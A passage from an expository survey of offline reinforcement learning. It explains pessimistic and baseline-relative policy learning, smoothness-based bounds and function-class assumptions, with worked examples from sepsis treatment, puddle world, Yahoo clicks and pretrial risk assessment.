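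Comparing the policies in the same environment also avoids needless caution. In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, a new policy gains 1 in a well-recorded state. Both policies then enter a poorly recorded state worth either 10 or −10. The new policy returns 11 or −9 and the baseline returns 10 or −10, so the new policy is better by 1 either way. A common safety test accepts a new policy only if its lowest return exceeds the baseline's highest, a condition the baseline itself would fail. Under this test, the new policy is rejected because −9 is less than 10.

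The best policy may have to randomize here too. In another example, the baseline returns 2 in the first of two possible environments and 1 in the second. One alternative returns 3 and 1, and the other returns 2 in both. Neither improves on the baseline in both environments, but choosing between them with equal probability gains 0.5 on average in each.

### Approximations and their results

Minimising baseline regret is NP-hard in general, and so is finding the worst environment for one fixed policy. That environment has to give the policy a low return and the baseline a high one, although both returns may depend on the same transitions.

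Petrik and colleagues approximate the problem by treating the estimated transitions for the baseline's actions as exact and then solving the resulting maximin problem. They justify this by arguing that the data often come from running the baseline and that errors affecting both policies tend to cancel. But the smaller set of MDPs this leaves may exclude the true one, so the proof of safety no longer applies.

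They tested the approximation on a grid that represents customers using a website and averaged the results over 40 runs. With few samples, it improved on the baseline by much more than the other methods did. Planning as if the estimated model were exact could do far worse than the baseline. The data came from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, so the method did well even without the first of its two justifications. In a second test, on buying and selling electricity with a battery, it did best in most cases, though that result is an average of only five runs.

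Simão and colleagues study SPIBB, which avoids the worst-case calculation. It copies the baseline's probabilities for every state-action pair with fewer than a chosen number of records, and optimizes the rest of the policy in the estimated MDP. If the baseline is the logging policy and the log is infinite, SPIBB never takes an action in a state where the log has no record of it.

For finite logs, its guarantee is weak. In a problem the size of the sepsis one, with γ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, a state-action pair would need about 4.8 billion records before the error term fell to 10, where the largest possible return is 100. The guarantee also includes the improvement in the estimated MDP, which may offset part of this error. If nobody knows the doctors' policy, the planner has to estimate it from the log. Simão and colleagues' bound on the additional loss from this estimation is about 130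 for the 21,189 sepsis stays, more than the largest possible return. In their experiments, however, estimating the baseline policy reduced performance only slightly.

### Relative pessimism in larger problems

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the comparison with the logging policy to problems too large for a table of states. Their algorithm, ATAC, is a game between an actor, which chooses a policy π, and a critic, which chooses a value function f. The actor tries to maximize

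L(π, f) = average over logged steps of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ],

where f(s, π) is the average value of the actions π would take in state s, and a is the logged action. If f gives the true values of π, then L equals 1 − γ times the difference between π's return and the logging policy's.

The critic minimizes L(π, f) + λ · E(π, f), where E is the average squared Bellman error and λ is its weight. E measures how inconsistent f is with the logged rewards and transitions.

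Cheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the resulting policy is at least as good as the logging policy for every λ ≥ 0. They assume the critic can represent every policy's true values and the actor can copy the logging policy. The true values have no Bellman error, so the critic can always choose them without penalty, and its minimum is never above the true difference in L. L is 0 for the logging policy whatever f is, so the actor's best policy has an L of at least 0 and a true improvement at least as large as its L.

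Suppose the logging policy takes two actions equally often, one worth 0.4 per step and the other 0.6. At λ = 0, the critic does not have to fit the rewards. If the actor takes the better action more often, the critic gives that action a low value, so the actor can do no better than copy the logging policy. As λ grows, the critic has to fit the rewards, and the actor can safely take the better action more often.

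Cheng and colleagues call the usual maximin approach absolute pessimism. At λ = 0, its critic could assign a value of 0 to everything, so all policies, including the logging policy, would score the same. If the log were exact and the critic had to fit it, subtracting the logging policy's return would make no difference, as on M(K). The subtraction protects against a badly chosen λ, which is useful because such settings are hard to tune without trying the policy.

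In one simulated control task, ATAC beat the logging policy for values of λ from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range. ATAC also outperformed the leading methods of 2022 across a set of standard control tasks. However, Jiang and Xie point out that the neural-network version updates its value estimates in a way that breaks the theoretical guarantee. The evidence that this version is safe across settings of λ therefore comes only from experiments on those tasks, and a hospital using it could not rely on the proof.

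## How far does it help to assume that nearby states behave alike?

In M(K), an unseen state-action pair can have any outcome, even if the log contains thousands of records of the same action in almost the same state. With continuous measurements, almost every pair is unseen. But a doctor would expect a patient at 38.9 °C to respond to a drug much like a patient at 39.0 °C.

Lipschitz continuity makes this objection precise. A function is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant L if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. If the recovery rate has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 per degree, it can differ by at most 0.01 between these two patients.

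### A smaller set of environments

Fonteneau and colleagues apply this condition to deterministic environments. Let f(x, u) be the next state and ρ(x, u) the reward after action u in state x. They assume that we know two constants, L_f and L_ρ, such that for every action u and all states x and x′,

‖f(x, u) − f(x′, u)‖ ≤ L_f · ‖x − x′‖ and |ρ(x, u) − ρ(x′, u)| ≤ L_ρ · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the states. Together with an exact match to the log, these limits define their compatible set.

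The constant L_f limits how fast two similar cases drift apart. If two patients start 0.1 apart and get the same treatments, they are at most 0.1 · L_f apart after one step and 0.1 · L_f² apart after two.

The planner starts in a known state and commits to a sequence of T actions. The return is the undiscounted sum of the T rewards. The planner looks for the sequence whose worst return over the set of environments is highest, so this is maximin planning again, but over a smaller set.

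### From functions to a list of numbers

Nature still has infinitely many functions to choose from, but a sequence of T actions visits only T states, and the return depends only on what happens there. Fonteneau and colleagues show that nature can therefore choose the visited states and their rewards directly. These choices must satisfy the Lipschitz limits relative to every record of the same action, and relative to each other wherever the sequence repeats an action. With 25 steps and two measurements per state, nature chooses 73 numbers.

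This works only if values that obey the limits at a few points can always be extended to functions that obey them everywhere. The paper's proof interpolates linearly between the points, but the resulting function can exceed the limits when each state consists of two or more measurements. The result still holds by the extension theorems of McShane and Kirszbraun, provided the state space is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its states).

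Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues (2012) prove in *Min Max Generalization for Two-Stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* that even this smaller problem is NP-hard with only two steps. Each record of the first action confines the next state to a ball centred on the state where the record ended. The ball's radius is L_f · D, where D is the distance from the start to the state where the record began. The worst-case next state is the point inside all these balls that is as far as possible from the states where the second action is known to do well.

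Finding the farthest point is NP-hard even if the second action has a single record. In the proof, the farthest points are the corners of a cube, and each corner stands for one set of answers to d yes-or-no questions, where d is also the number of measurements per state. The proof therefore concerns states with many measurements.

### Stitching logged steps together

A planner that cannot compute the worst return exactly can use a lower bound instead. Fonteneau and colleagues derive one by joining logged steps and subtracting a penalty for each gap between them.

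The first ingredient is a limit on how much a small change of state can matter. Suppose N steps remain and the actions are fixed. If we move the current state by a distance D, the next reward changes by at most L_ρ · D, the one after it by at most L_ρ · L_f · D, and so on. The total change is at most L_N · D, where

L_N = L_ρ · (1 + L_f + L_f² + … + L_f^(N−1)).

This holds in every environment in the set. Now take any record of the planned first action. Starting where the record started, rather than at the true start, changes the return by at most L_T times the distance between the two. From there, the log gives the reward and the next state exactly. With T − 1 steps left, we jump from that next state to the start of some record of the second action, and lose at most L_(T−1) times the length of the jump. Continuing to the end gives

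return ≥ sum over t from 0 to T − 1 of [ rₜ − L_(T−t) · gₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward in the record used for step t and gₜ is the gap before it.

Suppose three logged steps each have a reward of 1, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, and L_ρ is 1:

| Step | Gap | Deduction if L_f = 1 | Deduction if L_f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
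| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guaranteed return | | 3 − 0.7 = 2.3 | 3 − 1.3 = 1.7 |

When L_f is 2, the first gap, though half as long as the second, lowers the worst-case return more because its effect has more steps to grow.

The stitched bound uses only one record per step, so it can be lower than the return that several records together guarantee. Suppose the state is a single number, both constants are 1, and the plan starts at 0 and takes the first action, then the second. The log has the first action at −0.2, leading to 0.8, and at 0.2, leading to 1.2. It has the second action once, at 1. Every logged reward is 1. The next state must lie within 0.2 of both 0.8 and 1.2, so it is exactly 1. The first reward is at least 0.8 and the second is 1, so the worst possible return is 1.8. The stitched bound is only 1.4, because it subtracts 2 × 0.2 for the first gap and 0.2 for the second from the logged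 total of 2.

For problems with two steps, Fonteneau and colleagues give two better bounds, both computable in polynomial time. The simpler one treats the first reward separately. For the second, it keeps one record of each action, solves the reduced problem exactly and takes the best result over all choices of records. In the example, it still gives 1.4. The other, a Lagrangian relaxation, replaces the limits with weighted penalties and can use all the records at once. It gives 1.8, which is the exact answer.

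They prove that the Lagrangian bound is at least as high as the simpler one, which is at least as high as the stitched bound, and that none of the three exceeds the true worst return. They also tested all three on a simulated problem with two measurements per state and up to 450 records. Over 100 random logs of each size, the Lagrangian bound was much tighter on average, and the actions it selected led to higher returns. When the records lay on a regular grid, all three bounds led to equally good actions. They cover only two-step problems and leave longer ones to future work.

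### Planning as a search for a path

A planner can maximize the stitched bound without trying every sequence of actions, which helps with longer problems. *A Cautious Approach to Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, presents an algorithm that does this, called CGRL (Cautious Generalization Reinforcement Learning).

CGRL searches a graph with T columns of points, one column per step, and each column has one point for every record in the log. A link from one record to a record in the next column is worth the second record's reward minus the deduction for the gap between them. The most valuable path from the starting state to the last column gives the best records to stitch together, and their actions form the plan. To find this path, CGRL works through the columns from left to right and keeps only the best path to each point.

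With n records, there are n² links between each pair of neighboring columns, so the work grows with n²T. In the experiment described below, n is 164,836 and T is 25, which gives about 650 billion links. That is a lot for such a small problem, but far fewer than the 4²⁵ (about 10¹⁵) possible action sequences.

CGRL sometimes finds the best sequence for certain. Let α be the greatest distance from any state to the nearest record of any given action. The stitched bound is then within C · α of the true return, where

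C = T · L_ρ + (1 + L_f) · (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_T).

Let ε be the difference between the best return and the next best. If C · α is less than ε, the best sequence has a guaranteed return above the true return of every inferior sequence. An inferior sequence's guaranteed return never exceeds its true return, so CGRL chooses a sequence with the best return.

With three steps and both constants equal to 1, C is 3 + 2 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 15. If the best sequence is better than the next by 0.15, α has to be below 0.01. When the state is a single number between 0 and 1, that requires about 50 evenly spaced records of each action. A square grid for states made up of two such numbers requires about 5,000 records of each action, and a grid for ten numbers requires about 10²².

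A log that is dense everywhere is sufficient for a good bound, but not necessary. Fonteneau and colleagues point out that the bound for a particular starting state depends on the records near the planned trajectory, so it can be good even if the log is sparse elsewhere. A hospital with many records of typical patients but few of unusual ones might get a useful guarantee only for the typical patients.

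### Going round the puddle

Fonteneau and colleagues tested CGRL on a version of puddle world, a standard test problem. A robot on a plane moves 0.1 in one of four directions at each of 25 steps. The best rewards are near the point (1, 1), but a puddle with large negative rewards lies between that area and the start. The full log contains all four moves from each point of a 203-by-203 grid. For a second log, they removed the records that started in the puddle.

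One experiment compared CGRL with fitted Q iteration, which repeatedly fits a regression model, here a collection of randomized decision trees, to the same kind of targets as Q-learning. With the full log, both methods took the robot round the puddle and earned similar rewards. When the puddle records were removed, CGRL still took the robot round, but fitted Q iteration sent it straight through because the trees had in effect given the area with no records the values of the dry ground next to it.

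Fitted Q iteration and CGRL both assume that nearby states are alike. Fitted Q iteration uses a neighbor's value as its estimate, however far away the neighbor is, while CGRL first subtracts an amount that grows with the distance.

The guarantee was useless, though. Fonteneau and colleagues set L_ρ to about 1.37 million, whereas the steepest slope in their reward formula is roughly 9,000. The start is 0.017 from the nearest record, and every later move ends at least 0.0015 from the nearest one. The deductions add up to about 1.2 million, but no route can earn more than about 800. The guaranteed return is therefore about −1.2 million, although a robot that spent all 25 steps in the deepest part of the puddle would lose only about 16,000. Even with L_ρ at 9,000, the deductions would be nearly 8,000.

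With such a large constant, no reward can make up for jumping to a record other than the nearest one. CGRL therefore stayed in areas with records and chose the best logged rewards there. A planner that banned moves into areas without records would probably have gone round the puddle too. The experiment is good evidence for caution about missing data, but it provides little evidence of how much the smoothness assumption adds.

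### Where the constants come from

The log can show that a constant is too small, but not that it is large enough. If two records of the same action start from states 0.1 apart and their rewards differ by 0.3, L_ρ is at least 3. The largest such ratio in the log is only a lower limit, because the reward may change faster where there are no records. For example, a drug may be harmless until kidney function falls below some threshold, and a log that contains only patients above that threshold would have no sign of the change.

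An engineer might get the constants from the physics of a machine, but nobody has a comparable theory for patients with sepsis. If the constants are too small, the set may exclude the true environment and the guarantee fails, while if they are too large, the guarantee may be as uninformative as in puddle world. The distance measure is also a choice, and the constants have to change with it. For example, two patients with different temperatures are further apart when temperature is recorded in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius.

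The bound is also very sensitive to L_f in long problems. With 25 steps, an L_ρ of 1 and a first gap of 0.01, the deduction for that gap is 0.09 if L_f is 0.9, 0.25 if L_f is 1 and about 335,000 if L_f is 2. When L_f has to be above 1, as it does in an unstable system, the deduction grows exponentially with the number of steps. Only gaps of zero avoid this growth, so the guarantee can still be good if the log contains a nearly complete run from the same start.

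Smoothness does not help with an action that nobody has ever taken. Fonteneau and colleagues require every action to appear in the log at least once, because their limits come from comparing the same action in different states. In the one-state example, u can therefore still be anywhere from 0 to 1. If doctors gave a drug to some patients, we can use smoothness to learn something about similar patients who did not get it. When no patient has had the drug, we need an assumption that connects different actions, such as that neighboring doses have similar effects. Khan and colleagues cite work by Higbee and by Manski that makes assumptions about how the outcome changes with the action.

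### Smooth averages for a single decision

Deterministic environments are a poor model of medicine. Two patients whose measurements differ by 0.001 may get the same drug, and one may recover while the other dies. If recovery has a reward of 1 and death a reward of 0, L_ρ would have to be at least 1,000. Khan and colleagues avoid this by applying the Lipschitz limit to average outcomes. For a single decision, they write μ(x) for the average outcome of an action among patients with measurements x. They assume that μ(x) and μ(x′) differ by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

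We can estimate μ from the data where the log covers the action. At a point x that the log doesn't cover, each covered point x′ gives a lower bound of μ(x′) − L · distance(x, x′), and the best lower bound is the highest of these. The best upper bound is the lowest value of μ(x′) + L · distance(x, x′) over all covered points.

Uncovered points never tighten each other's bounds, because a path from a covered point through another uncovered point is at least as long as the direct path. The bounds therefore have a simple formula that takes on the order of n² operations to compute, whereas a general method could take on the order of n⁵. Khan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, no narrower bounds are possible under the assumption that nearby states behave alike.

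In the earlier hospital example, the new rule gives 20% of patients an untried treatment, and Manski's bounds on the overall recovery rate are 0.56 and 0.76. If each uncovered patient is 0.1 away from the nearest covered patients, who recover 70% of the time, then with L = 2 the uncovered patients' recovery rate is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the overall rate is between 0.66 and 0.74. With L = 7 or more, the bounds are 0.56 and 0.76 again.

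Manski's bounds could not show whether the new rule was better than a current rule with a 60% recovery rate. Under the smoothness assumption, the new rule is better for any L below 5. Khan and colleagues recommend finding the largest L for which the conclusion holds and then asking whether the outcome is believably that smooth, rather than fixing L in advance.

They tested the method on one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site showed featured articles at random. They kept a subset of 10,086 visits to imitate a more selective logging policy, under which users who seemed unlikely to click saw only the more promising half of the articles. They evaluated policies that showed all the articles to more of these users, and compared the results with the original random data.

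A fitted model that extrapolated to the missing cases overestimated the click rate. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 73.5% narrower than Manski's when the log did not cover 16.8% of visits, and 91.5% narrower when it did not cover 4.3%. For larger L, the smoothness bounds consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the random data.

These reductions are less impressive than they look. Khan and colleagues give 4.5% as an example of a click rate that a site might require. If actual rates are near that, most of the Manski range consists of implausibly high rates, which even a weak assumption can rule out. But showing that one of the new policies reached 4.5% required assuming that L was at most 0.5.

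A second experiment shows how far data can test the constant L. Khan and colleagues turned a standard dataset of 1,299 yeast samples into a decision problem in which each action is a guess at the sample's class. The logging policy never guessed a class to which a fitted model assigned a probability below 5%. The fitted averages were compatible with L = 1 in 78.5% of trials with 1,000 records, but in only 0.2% with 2,000. Ruling out L = 2 took more data, and the averages were still compatible with it in 10.6% of trials with 10,000 records.

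With L = 3, no trial showed a conflict, and at 10,000 records the bounds contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 96.9% of trials. These results support L = 3 but don't prove it, since Manski's bounds, which don't assume smoothness, did so in 99.2% of trials. The test also depends on the fitted model, because a jagged model can make a smooth outcome look rough.

Assuming smoothness makes the ends of the range harder to estimate. Halving the typical error takes four times as much data for Manski's bounds, but about 128 times as much for the smoothness bounds with five measurements per patient. Each extra measurement doubles that multiple. More measurements also tend to put patients further apart, which widens the smoothness bounds.

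### Changing a pre-trial risk assessment

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of bound to choose a policy for a risk assessment that US judges consult when deciding whether to release someone before trial. The assessment uses a fixed rule to turn a person's age and criminal history into scores and a recommendation. Two people with the same age and history always get the same scores, so the log has no record of what happens when such people get different scores.

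Suppose a rule flags everyone with four points or more as high risk. Among people with three points, who are not flagged, 10% commit a new offense. If we assume that the rate without a flag changes by at most 5 percentage points for each point of the score, that rate would be at most 15% for people with four points and 20% for people with five.

Suppose also that the rate of new offenses with a flag is 14% at four points and 15% at five, and that we count the harm of flagging someone as equal to 3 percentage points of new offenses. The total harm with a flag is then 17 at four points and 18 at five. A worst-case planner removes the flag at four points, where the total without it is at most 15, and keeps it at five, where the total without it could be 20. If the assumed limit were 8 percentage points per point instead of 5, the planner would keep both flags.

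A planner who maximizes the worst case never does worse than the existing rule, apart from sampling error, as with baseline regret when the baseline is the logging policy. Ben-Michael and colleagues allow for sampling error by using a confidence band that holds for all the estimated averages at once. If the smoothness assumption is true, this band lets them limit the probability that the new rule is worse than the existing one.

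The band makes their bounds wide. In a simplified version of the yeast experiment, Khan and colleagues found that this method gave intervals 43% to 58% wider than those from their own method. They argue that the extra width is useful for choosing a policy safely but unnecessary for estimating the value of one policy.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, which randomized whether judges saw the risk assessment but kept the scoring rule fixed. They found that some parts of the assessment could safely be changed to classify more people as lower risk, under a wide range of assumptions about how harmful new offenses and detention are. For several other parts, the data were not informative enough to justify any change.

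## How far does it help to assume a known family of models?

Smoothness lets us generalize between similar states, but a family of models can also let us generalize between different actions. We describe each state-action pair by a few measured properties, called *features*, and assume that the same formula gives every pair's reward from its features. If the log determines the numbers in that formula, we can calculate rewards for pairs that the log does not contain.

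Consider patients in a single state, and give each treatment two features: φ₁ is 1 if the treatment includes fluids, and φ₂ is 1 if it includes a vasopressor. Suppose the average reward is linear in these features, θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂, with θ₁ and θ₂ unknown. The log contains fluids alone, (1, 0), with an average reward of 0.6, and the vasopressor alone, (0, 1), with 0.3. Then θ₁ is 0.6 and θ₂ is 0.3, so the combination (1, 1), which no doctor has tried, has an average reward of 0.9.

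In M(K), the combination could be worth anything from 0 to 1, and maximin planning would choose fluids alone. But the combination is worth 0.9 in every linear environment that fits the log, so maximin planning over only those environments would choose the combination.

We can add a third feature for steroids, which appear in no logged treatment. Fluids with a steroid, (1, 0, 1), are then worth 0.6 + θ₃, and the log puts no limit on θ₃. If this is the only treatment with a steroid, its reward can still be anything from 0 to 1, as in M(K).

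### An interaction that the log cannot show

Suppose the fluids and the vasopressor interact, so that the true reward is 0.6φ₁ + 0.3φ₂ + κφ₁φ₂. In both logged treatments one of the features is 0, so κ has no effect on the log. The linear formula fits a million records equally well whether κ is 0 or −0.9. If κ is −0.9, the combination is the worst treatment, with a true reward of 0, but the planner would expect a reward of 0.9 and give it to every patient.

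Checking the fit doesn't help, because two coefficients can match any two averages exactly. A log with half doses of both drugs, (½, ½), would test the linear formula, which predicts 0.45 there, whereas κ = −0.9 gives 0.225. A combination that is harmful only at full dose would still pass this test.

We can also assume that the interaction is limited instead of absent. The combination beats fluids alone for every κ above −0.3, so a doctor has to judge whether a worse interaction is plausible.

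### Feature coverage

The coverage coefficient C_π is infinite for a policy that always gives the combination, since the log has no record of it. For linear families, Jiang and Xie describe a measure that can still be finite. Let E_π[φ] be the policy's average feature vector over its discounted time, and let Σ_D be the average of the matrix φφᵀ over the data. The *feature coverage* is

E_π[φ]ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ E_π[φ].

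If the log contains the two treatments equally often, Σ_D is a diagonal matrix with both diagonal entries equal to ½, so both diagonal entries of its inverse are 2. The policy's average feature vector is (1, 1), so the feature coverage is 2 + 2 = 4.

A feature coverage of 4 means that estimating the untried combination takes four times as many records as estimating, to the same accuracy, a treatment that makes up the whole log. Suppose each reward has variance σ². The estimate of θ₁ uses half of the n records, so its variance is 2σ²/n. The estimate of θ₂ uses the other half and has the same variance, so the variance of their sum is 4σ²/n. If 90% of the records were of fluids, the feature coverage would be 1/0.9 + 1/0.1, or about 11.

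C_π requires records of every state-action pair that π uses, while feature coverage only requires records whose features combine to give π's average feature vector. If each pair had its own feature, records of one pair would provide no information about another, and the formula would become the sum of d^π(s, a)²/μ(s, a), which is infinite if π uses a pair missing from the log.

Unknown effects can cancel because only the average matters. Suppose the third feature is instead a change in dose, +1 or −1, and the log contains only the usual dose. A policy that gives fluids and chooses between the higher and lower dose with equal probability has the average vector (1, 0, 0). Its reward is 0.6 for every θ₃, although we don't know the effect of either dose. Jiang and Xie note that the penalty method of Jin and colleagues cannot use this cancellation, because it subtracts a separate penalty at each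 pair.

With more than one decision, we also need to know where unseen actions lead. In a *linear MDP*, the next-state probabilities are linear in the features too, so a state-action pair with features halfway between those of two logged pairs has a next-state distribution halfway between theirs. The combination (1, 1) could not occur in such an MDP, even if a linear formula seems reasonable for rewards, because its next-state probabilities would add up to 2.

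### Families of value functions

A family of models has to describe where every action leads, which is a lot to specify when a state is a scan or a full medical record. Many algorithms instead start from a class F of candidate value functions. For a policy π, the function they want is Q^π(s, a), the return from taking a in s and following π afterwards. It is the only function that satisfies the Bellman equation f = T^π f, where

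(T^π f)(s, a) = average of r + γ · f(s′, π).

*Realizability* means that F contains Q^π. The corresponding assumption is enough to learn from data in ordinary prediction problems, but realizability isn't enough here because a record contains only one of the possible next states.

For example, suppose a treatment leads with equal probability to a good state with a reward of 1 or a bad state with a reward of 0, and the episode ends after either. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.45 for the treatment, 1 for the good state and 0 for the bad one. In any single record of the treatment, r + γf(s′) is either 0.9 or 0, so the true value is always off by 0.45, a squared error of 0.20. A wrong function that keeps 0.45 for the treatment but values the two final states at 0.78 and 0.22 has squared errors that total only 0.11 over the two steps. Minimizing this error therefore favors the wrong function,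 no matter how long the log is.

The usual remedy is to subtract the smallest squared error that any g in F achieves on the same targets. This leaves 0 for the true function, since no g can predict the coin toss, and 0.05 for the wrong function, all from the final states. The subtraction removes exactly the random part only if F contains T^π f, the best predictor of those targets. *Bellman completeness* is the assumption that F contains T^π f for every f in F.

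Adding functions to F can only help with realizability, but it may break completeness, because each new f also needs its own T^π f in the class. In a linear MDP, the class of linear functions is complete because applying T^π to any function gives one that is linear in the features.

### Planning over a version space

The *version space* of a policy π is the set of functions in F whose estimated squared Bellman error, after the subtraction, is below a threshold. The threshold is just large enough to keep Q^π in the set with high probability. Each function in the set gives an estimate of π's return, which is the function's average value at the start of an episode. As in maximin planning over environments, the planner uses the lowest of these estimates as the policy's guaranteed return and chooses the policy with the highest guarantee.

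Let Π be the set of policies the planner considers. By the same comparison-policy argument as before, Jiang and Xie show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ c · V_max/(1−γ) · √( C_π · ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n ),

where |F| and |Π| are the sizes of the two classes and c is a constant. In a linear family, feature coverage can replace C_π. With γ = 0.99, a feature coverage of 4 and a permitted shortfall of 10 out of 100, the bound asks for about 4 million records, leaving out c and the logarithm. The number of states does not appear.

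The theorem needs realizability for every policy in Π, but completeness only for the comparison policy. If completeness fails for another policy, the subtraction removes too much, and more wrong functions stay in that policy's version space. The policy's guaranteed return may be too low, but it is still a valid lower bound because Q^π stays in the version space. The planner also doesn't need to know C_π, which depends on which states and actions π visits and so is usually unknown.

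### Good coverage and the right class can still fail

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability without completeness would not be enough, even if the log covered every policy well. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with the following construction.

An episode begins with a choice between two actions. Action 1 leads to a state W. Action 2 leads to one of a large number of intermediate states, but only to those in a hidden subset, which Foster and colleagues call planted. From a planted state the process moves to X or Y, and from an unplanted state to Z or Y. It then stays there forever, with the same reward at every step. No choice after the first has any effect. There are two versions:

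| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a planted state (otherwise Y) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unplanted state (otherwise Y) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in W, X, Y | 3γ/8, 1, 0 | 3γ/8, 1, 0 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |

With γ = 0.95, action 1 returns 6.77 in both versions. Action 2 returns 4.51 in version 1 and 9.03 in version 2, so the learner has to find out which version is true.

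The log consists of separate steps, with the intermediate states drawn uniformly and no records of Z. From a random intermediate state, the chance of moving to X is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 in version 1 and 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 in version 2. The chances of moving to Y (1/2) and Z (3/8) are also the same in both versions. A learner can tell the versions apart only if the same intermediate state appears more than once, for example as the destination of action 2 and then as the start of another record. With a million intermediate states, a log of 1,000 records contains fewer than 0.2 such repeats on average.

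Both assumptions still hold. Within a version, all intermediate states have the same value, whether planted or not, so F needs only two functions, one per version. The coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs a log that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, so a thousand times as many states require at least ten times as many records. The number of states has no upper limit.

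The problem is caused by what Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*, which here means that the log includes unplanted states that no policy can reach. If the log contained only planted states, a few records would show how often they lead to X. Mixing in records from unplanted states obscures this frequency.

The completeness assumption excludes this example. Applying version 2's Bellman operator to version 1's value function gives planted and unplanted states different values, so F would need a separate function for every possible planted subset. With 20 intermediate states, of which 5 are planted, there are already 15,504 subsets. A family of models would likewise need a separate model for each subset. It would contain the true model, but Uehara and Sun's bound depends on the logarithm of the family's size, which would be about 693,000 for a million intermediate states.

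### Do complete episodes help?

A hospital would not collect a log of separate steps, including steps from unreachable states. In Foster and colleagues' second construction, policies generate the data, but Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) object in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that it uses only the first two steps of each episode. They study how to evaluate a given policy from complete episodes generated by one logging policy. Even with complete episodes, the data required can grow exponentially with the number of steps H, although the coverage coefficient of every policy grows only as a power of H.

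Jia and colleagues explain the difficulty by merging all states that have the same values under every function in F. In a very large state space, hardly any state appears twice, so a learner can do little better than treat merged states as one and average their transitions over the log. The difficulty then depends on whether the log covers the policy in this merged model. In Foster and colleagues' example, action 2 leads to Z with probability 3/8 in the merged model, but the log has no records of Z. The result is about evaluating policies, so it leaves open whether complete episodes would make it easier to find a good policy.

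### When the log covers only the best policy

Many practical algorithms estimate only Q*, the value function of the best policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* proves that such algorithms can fail even if F contains Q*, F is Bellman complete and the log covers the best policy well. In its example, F has four functions and the best policy's coverage coefficient is 2.

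The first choice is between u and v. One of them pays 1 with probability ½ and leads to group A, while the other pays 1 with probability ½ + Δ and leads to group B. The learner doesn't know which is which, or which states belong to which group. At the end there are three actions, x, y and z, but the log contains only z, which pays 0 after group A and 1 after group B. After group A, either x or y pays 1, but the other pays −2. (The rewards can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.)

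A learner that knew the environment could earn 1 at the end in either group, so under Q* the choice between u and v changes the return by only Δ. A cautious learner has to end with z, so the wrong first choice lowers its return by 1 + Δ. With Δ = 0.01, finding the better action from the first-step rewards takes on the order of 10,000 records. Matching states between first-step and second-step records takes a number of records on the order of the square root of the number of states.

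So a learner can estimate Q* almost exactly and still be unable to tell which policy is safe. Version-space pessimism avoids this problem only by making a stronger assumption, because its function class must contain the values of the policy that ends with z. Those values differ between the groups, so the class would again need a function for every way of dividing the states into groups.

The paper also criticizes a common way of being pessimistic with Q*, which picks the candidate function whose best value is lowest and then takes that function's best action. Suppose one candidate gives two actions values of 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The rule picks the second candidate and its second action, which loses 1 if the first candidate is correct. Choosing the action whose lowest value across the candidates is highest instead gives the first action, which loses at most 0.02.

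### Which assumptions are enough, and can a log confirm them?

The table below draws mostly on the same paper's summary of known results. "Enough" means that the amount of data required need not grow with the number of states, except through any effect that number has on the size of the family.

| The family contains | The log covers | Further assumption | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true model | The comparison policy | None | Yes |
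| The values of every policy | The comparison policy | Completeness | Yes |
| The values of every policy | Every policy | None | No |
| Q* | Every policy | Completeness | Yes |
| Q* | The best policy | Completeness | No |
| Q* | The best policy | Completeness and a linear family | Yes |
| Q* | The best policy | Completeness and a large gap between the best and second-best actions | Yes |
| Q* | Every state that any action can lead to, in proportion to its probability | None | Yes |

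We can use a log to refute some of these assumptions, but not to confirm them. Records of half doses might show that rewards are not linear, but a linear model that fits every logged state-action pair could still be wrong about the unlogged ones. The gap between actions depends on the values of actions that may never appear in the log. We can compute Σ_D from the data, but a policy's average features over many steps depend on which states it visits, and we don't know those once it reaches states or actions outside the log.

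Testing a class of value functions is even harder. Jiang and Xie point out that the methods described above cannot choose correctly between just two candidates, even with good coverage and one candidate exactly right, without a helper class that satisfies completeness. A hospital that tried several neural networks on its log would have the same difficulty choosing among them.

The planner can avoid relying on an unknown gap by subtracting from the return a penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as an estimate of what the doctors do. With a suitable penalty, each state has a single best mix of actions, and the amount of data required grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall. This method still requires completeness or a similar assumption about the class. Its guarantee applies to the return minus the penalty, so if the reference policy is poor, a policy that does well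 by that measure may still be a poor treatment plan.

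## What worst case do practical algorithms plan against?

The planners described so far start with a set of environments and look for a policy that does well even in the worst of them. People who build algorithms for large problems usually start by changing a value update, a reward or a learned model to discourage unfamiliar actions, and this change determines which environments the algorithm guards against. In an appendix, Ni and colleagues work out the resulting set for several families of algorithms.

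### Leaving unlogged actions out of the maximum

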